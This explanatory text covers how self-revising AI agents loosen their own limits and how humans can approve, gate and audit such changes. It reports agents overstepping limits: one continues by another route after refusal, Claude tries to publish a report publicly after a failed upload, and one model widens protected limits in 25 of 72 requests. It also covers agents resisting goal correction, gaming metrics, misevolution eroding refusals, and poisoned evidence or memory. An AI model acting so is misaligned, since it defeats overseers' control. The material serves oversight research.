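Better information helps people refuse bad requests, but it takes time to read. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four displays. The first gave a short description of the action, the second added the exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full event log. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one sentence (for example, that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows") and linked to the supporting events.

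The table applies some of the measured error rates to the earlier example, in which a revision gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. It leaves out any losses from waiting.

| Authorizer | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the system acts at once) | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's testers, assuming they approve every good request | 100% | 86% | 1.8 |
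| Volunteers with a short description | 92% | 55% | 3.1 |
| Volunteers with a full log | 88% | 33% | 4.2 |
| Volunteers with the consequence stated | 86% | 24% | 4.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the consequence stated. Waymo's messages to remote staff take about a quarter of a second or less, so most of the delay in getting consent is the time the person takes to decide.

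For a revision to a requirement, a request such as "Set maximum delivery time to 900 seconds?" is too thin to judge. The hospital robot's request could instead contain:

- **The purpose:** The ten-minute limit exists so that patients get hot food.
- **The exact change:** Allow fifteen minutes on two named wards until the broken lift works again, or for a week at most.
- **The consequence:** About 20 meals a day will arrive up to five minutes later.
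- **The evidence:** Of ten meals measured after fifteen minutes, four were too cold. Nobody has measured the soup.
- **The default:** If nobody answers within five minutes, the old limit stays and staff collect any late meals.

A supervisor who reads this will probably refuse and look for insulated trays. The first four items follow the principles Hossain and colleagues used for their display: state the original intention, identify the exact action, combine its effects into one statement, and let people check the evidence, including its gaps. The facts should come from trusted records rather than the system's account of what it did. If the proposed value changes after the supervisor approves it, the approval should lapse.

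A request should also make clear what a refusal covers. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests from an agent. The agent then continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. Anthropic describes a similar case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site. If the supervisor refuses a fifteen-minute limit, the robot should not get the same result by starting its clock five minutes later.

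Human approval, like an automated check, can become a formality. The hospital can test both by submitting deliberately bad revisions that can't take effect. If supervisors approve most of these, the hospital should send fewer requests, improve the information in them, or give the decision to a different authorizer.

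## Checking for limits that loosen over time

An authorizer usually judges one revision at a time. A supervisor who would refuse to extend the hospital robot's limit from ten minutes to twenty might approve ten extensions of one minute each, because each seems small compared with the current limit. To catch this, someone has to check how much a requirement has changed since deployment.

### Why weakening a requirement pays

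Suppose the hospital scores the robot by the share of meals that arrive within its current time limit. The score is 90% with a limit of ten minutes, 98% with fifteen minutes, and 100% with one day. The robot drives the same route at the same speed in all three cases, so the score rises only because the limit is looser. A requirement that every behavior satisfies always gives a perfect score.

Limits can loosen over time without bad intent, because any process that tries several versions of a requirement and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep the loosest.

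One remedy is to score every version by the same fixed standard, as Chu and Garlan did with the underwater vehicle. Another is to score how well the system achieves its purpose. If the hospital measured the temperature of the meals, a longer limit would improve the robot's score only if it led to hotter food.

### Which agents would change their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can rewrite its own goal would want to. Their agent has a utility function, a formula that gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and it chooses actions to maximize the total score it expects. Later scores count for less, because each step into the future multiplies them by a constant γ. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is

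1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

At any step, the agent can also replace its utility function with another. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways it might value the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores the future by whatever goals it will have then.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present goals, but predicts its later actions as if changing itself would not affect them.
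- A "realistic" agent scores the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

Suppose the hospital robot scores 1 for each meal on time and 0 for each late one, and 80% of its meals are on time. It could switch to a goal that scores 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to hurry, and perhaps 10% of its meals would be on time. Ignoring the step at which the switch takes place, the three kinds of agent would value the options as follows:

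| Agent | Keep the goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to "always 1" is an optimal choice in every situation. An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may change itself for the worse by accident. A realistic agent may still alter itself, for example to compute faster, but every later version still chooses the actions that are best by the original goal.

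The proofs assume that the agent always finds the best action, knows exactly which of its actions would change it, and can make any change at any time. They also assume that nobody else can change its goal and that the original goal is the right one. Real systems meet none of these conditions fully, and a language model has no explicit formula for valuing the future that would show which kind of agent it resembles.

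One drawback of a realistic agent is that it will resist if its designers chose the wrong goal and want to correct it, for the same reason that it refuses to switch to "always 1". A robot whose goal was "deliver within ten minutes" would keep that limit even after insulated trays had made it pointless. If its goal was "patients get hot food", it could revise the time limit and judge the revision against that fixed goal. People would then need to keep the robot from changing the goal, and they would need a way to correct the goal that the robot could not block.

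Everitt and colleagues also point out that their theorem concerns an agent that changes its goal, not one that changes the evidence about whether it is reaching the goal. A system can loosen its limits by changing that evidence while its goal stays the same.

### A screening program that stopped flagging

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated this in software for a lender. The software receives alerts about people whose names match an official list or a negative news story, and either flags or clears each one. At first, the rule is to flag anyone with a relevant match who holds a stake of at least 25% in a company. Then the authorities reinterpret the rule in one of three ways:

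- The ownership threshold rises to between 30% and 50%.
- Some kinds of match no longer count by themselves.
- The threshold applies to the effective stake. Someone who owns 50% of a firm that owns 40% of the company has an effective stake of 20% and no longer qualifies.

All three changes make the old software flag too many people. It wrongly flagged 13% to 46% of those it should have cleared, compared with about 2% for software that followed the new rule correctly. The system therefore had a good reason to change, and an automatic search proposed small edits to its screening rules.

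Analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases, so they saw every false alarm but very few of the people the software should have flagged. At those rates, an edit that removes one false alarm can make the software miss almost 20 more people without raising the number of errors that analysts see.

Akhtyamov compared two ways of accepting edits. The first accepted an edit if it reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. The second used a gate that tested each edit on thousands of past cases labeled under the new rule. To pass, an edit had to produce a statistically significant improvement and break no more than 0.5% of previously correct results. Each method ran 90 times.

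| | Visible errors only | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 5,353 | 7,449 |
| Edits admitted | 550 | 144 |
| Harmful edits admitted | 309 | 0 |
| Runs ending with over 10% of flags missed | 49 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

An edit counted as harmful if it increased errors on a separate set of past cases. In one group of ten runs without the gate, the final software missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged. Its false-alarm rate was 2.0%, the same as for perfectly updated software, so a manager who watched only false alarms would have seen no problem.

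One edit stopped the software from treating an appearance on an official list as a reason to flag someone. It removed 287 false alarms and added 4, but the gate rejected it because it also made 864 of the 6,696 previously correct results (12.9%) wrong.

The study used simulated agents and no language model. A fixed rule with 2% random errors replaced the screening agent, and a random search wrote the proposals. All the data were synthetic, and the search always had the correct repair for the third reinterpretation among its options. The study therefore shows how the two acceptance methods treat good and bad edits, but not how often a real agent would propose them. Akhtyamov also warns that the count of zero harmful edits is weak evidence, because the gate's test cases and the audit's cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule.

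The failure without the gate also depended on the kind of change. When the ownership threshold rose, most edits that reduced false alarms were correct, and the average share of missed flags stayed at about 2% to 3%. Accepting edits because they reduce visible errors is dangerous when loosening a rule causes errors that go unseen.

The gate had to be given the new rule, so a person wrote it down and the software relabeled the past cases to match. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct one.

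An easier improvement might be to give more weight to errors that people are less likely to see. If analysts check a random 5% of cleared cases, each missed flag they find represents about 20, so counting it as 20 would remove the bias. However, 500 cases may contain too few checks for a reliable estimate, and Akhtyamov did not test this weighting.

### The cost of keeping every rule

A designer could keep limits from loosening over time by forbidding the system to change them. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, is similarly strict and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft emphasizes human control and should guide Microsoft's models from 2027.

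Such a rule addresses a real tendency. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, found that a model able to edit its own configuration widened protected limits in 25 of 72 ordinary requests when there was no safeguard against doing so.

Rigid rules also have a drawback, and the credit-screening simulation gives a rough idea of how large it is. For the middle level of difficulty, the table shows the average number of extra errors per run while the system was adapting, compared with software that had the correct rule from the start. The human engineer installs the correct rule after 2,000 cases, a delay that Akhtyamov assumed rather than measured.

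| Reinterpretation | Automatic, with gate | Human engineer | No change | Automatic, visible errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 82 | 295 | 498 | 139 |
| Fewer kinds of match | 236 | 455 | 780 | 940 |
| Effective stake | 228 | 293 | 498 | 1,126 |

In two of the three cases, software that never changed made fewer errors than software that accepted any visible improvement. So a ban on revision is better than careless revision when loosening a limit hides the errors it causes. But the ban was worse than waiting for an engineer in every case, and worse still than automatic revision with a gate.

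The gate can also be too rigid. In the hardest version of the effective-stake change, it rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and the software recovered in only 5 of 10 runs. The repair changed so many results that random errors alone pushed it past the 0.5% tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, all 10 runs recovered and the gate still admitted nothing harmful.

Microsoft's rule forbids a model from working around a limit, but not from asking someone to change it. A model that fails a task and reports why gives people the information they need to revise the limit. The drawback is the delay, as with the human engineer in the table. That delay is acceptable only when failing is safe, which it was not for the robotaxis in the San Francisco power outage. A designer who adopts Microsoft's rule should therefore decide how the system fails and who must respond to its reports.

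### When behavior loosens but the rules stay the same

An agent can become less safe without anyone editing a rule. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this misevolution and tests for it in agents that learn from their own work.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems three times. After each round, it summarized the strategies that had worked. Without changing the model, Shao and colleagues then asked the agent to write harmful code, once without the summaries and once with them in its prompt.

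| | Without accumulated strategies | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases, the agent with the summaries neither refused nor succeeded. Nobody had told it to refuse less often, and the problems it learned from were ordinary software bugs.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues had two smaller models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models had set, and measured the models' safety every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually over the whole period. Comparing each version with the one before it would have shown little change, but comparing it with the first version would have shown a clear trend.

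Agents can also learn to pursue a measure of success at the expense of what the measure is for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. In one, a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers began to offer refunds that nobody had asked for. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. The researchers designed the records to encourage that choice, so the figure does not show how often models would make it in normal use.

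Later work supports the general finding. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents on household and web tasks, with memories drawn only from harmless tasks. In the household tests, the success rate of harmful requests, measured every 20 steps, rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. This is a related experiment rather than an exact repetition, but it makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one coding agent.

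*Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026) describes one way this could happen in agents that turn their experience into reusable skills. An agent may record how it did a task but leave out the condition that made the method acceptable, or store an unsafe method under a broad label such as "monitoring". It may then apply the method to a harmless task with the same label. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends one check when an agent adopts a change and another when it later uses what it has stored. The admission tests described earlier cover only the first.

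### Evidence that someone else has staged

If a system loosens a limit because of what it sees or reads, someone who would benefit can stage a scene or send a message to trigger the change. The system may then follow its revision procedure correctly but rely on false evidence.

Such interference is more serious when a system can revise itself, because the effects can last. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that resetting an ordinary agent removes the effect of a malicious message, but an agent that updates itself may store the effect in its memory or tools. Every later session then starts from the altered version.

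Engineers should record what evidence led to each loosened limit and who could have controlled that evidence. An auditor can also look for patterns across revisions. If most of a delivery fleet's loosened limits trace back to one street corner or one sender, the explanation may be a real local condition, but someone should investigate.

### Measuring the total change

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1997 how organizations drift toward accidents. People under pressure to save money and effort make small adaptations, and each one works. Together, they move the organization toward the boundary of safe operation, even though nobody decides to cross it.

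A worked series shows why a check on each step can miss this. Suppose a car starts with a minimum following distance of 2 seconds and shortens it by 2% at a time. After n cuts the distance is

2 × 0.98ⁿ seconds

| Cuts so far | Minimum distance | Change from the previous minimum | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 s | −2% | −2.0% |
| 5 | 1.81 s | −2% | −9.6% |
| 6 | 1.77 s | −2% | −11.4% |
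| 15 | 1.48 s | −2% | −26.1% |
| 35 | 0.99 s | −2% | −50.7% |

A test that rejects any single cut of more than 5% would accept all 35 cuts. A limit of 10% on the total change from the original would stop the series at the sixth cut. If the designer had set a permitted range with a minimum of 1.5 seconds, it would stop the fifteenth cut. A range therefore gives some protection against drift, but it still allows the car to move to the loosest permitted value and stay there, whether or not conditions justify it.

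Percentage changes don't add exactly. For example, 35 successive cuts of 2% lower a limit by about 51%, not 70%. An auditor can instead add the logarithms of the ratios between each new limit and the one before it. Each 2% cut adds ln 0.98 = −0.0202 to the sum, which passes the threshold for a 10% total cut, ln 0.9 = −0.105, at the sixth cut. An auditor should also add up the changes without their signs. Ten cuts and ten increases of 2% leave the limit almost where it began, but 20 changes may mean that the system is reacting to noise.

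*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) turns part of Rasmussen's account into a monitor for software services. The monitor measures how far a service has moved from a fixed reference in the past. It also calculates which limit the service would reach first if it kept moving in its latest direction.

Krasnovsky tested it on the share of a service's attempts that were retries after a failure. In two recordings, the share was 16.67%, well below the 50% limit, but it had just fallen to 16.67% in one and risen to it in the other. A monitor that checked only the current value would have treated the two recordings the same.

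The monitor also separates a change in the system from a change in the limit. The margin is the limit minus the measured value, so

change in margin = change in limit − change in measured value

For a minimum, such as a following distance, the signs are reversed, so the limit loosens as it falls. Suppose a car keeps 2.1 seconds behind the car ahead when its minimum is 2.0, a margin of 0.1 seconds. After 12 cuts of 2%, the minimum is 1.57 seconds and the car keeps 1.7. The car is now 0.4 seconds closer, which is 10 meters at 25 meters per second. A report of margins alone would still show a slight improvement, from 0.1 to 0.13 seconds, because the minimum has fallen by 0.43.

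Measurements from different dates are comparable only if they describe the same thing. During Krasnovsky's eight recordings, engineers split, merged and replaced parts of the service. A monitor with an outdated list of parts could make 129 assessments of whether the service was within its limits, and 48 of them were wrong. Monitors with an updated list made 304 assessments, all correct. This is early evidence, because the faults were scripted and the limits had no established connection to real service failures. Krasnovsky has not yet tested whether engineers who see these measurements prevent more failures.

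### What an audit should compare

An auditor can check whether a change was justified by comparing the limits in force under the same conditions at different times, since the size of the total change doesn't show this. The underwater vehicle's limit in clear water should still be 5 seconds, as it was in the first year. If it is now 7 seconds, either a change meant for murky water has become permanent or the software has developed a bias toward longer limits. The delegation model assumed that the designer knew the size of this bias, which an auditor can estimate from these comparisons.

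The direction of the changes is another clue. Where conditions both improve and worsen, a system should tighten its limits about as often as it loosens them. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of 12 loosenings in a row would be 1 in 4,096. A steady cause, such as better brakes, could explain such a run, but the auditor should then be able to find that cause.

The audit must also test whether the system still serves its purpose, since the stated requirement may itself have drifted. The car's auditor should count near-collisions, and the lender's should check a random sample of the people its software cleared. An AI agent should face the same set of harmful requests every month, and the auditor should compare its answers with those it gave at deployment. The agent must not be able to read or learn from these tests. They could reveal the loss of safety that Shao and colleagues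 found, which no comparison of written rules would show. They could also detect a broad decline like the one in the Self-Healing Harness run where approved rules accumulated.

These tests need reliable instruments. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves after deployment, warns that a robot's model of its own body can go out of date. If the robot checks its revisions in a simulator that uses the old model, the model's errors affect every check. For example, a new walking speed could pass in simulation but be unsafe on a robot with a worn knee joint. The auditor should measure the real robot before trusting the simulator's predictions.

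Some revisions are right, so the original limit can't remain the reference forever. If the hospital keeps its insulated trays, fifteen minutes may become the proper limit, and people would soon stop reading an audit that reported the same 50% loosening every month. A person should then review the whole change from ten minutes, not just the latest step, before approving fifteen as the new reference. The system must never reset the reference itself, because each reset would let another series of small loosenings start from zero. The hospital should also keep each old reference on file so that a later auditor can measure the total change across resets.
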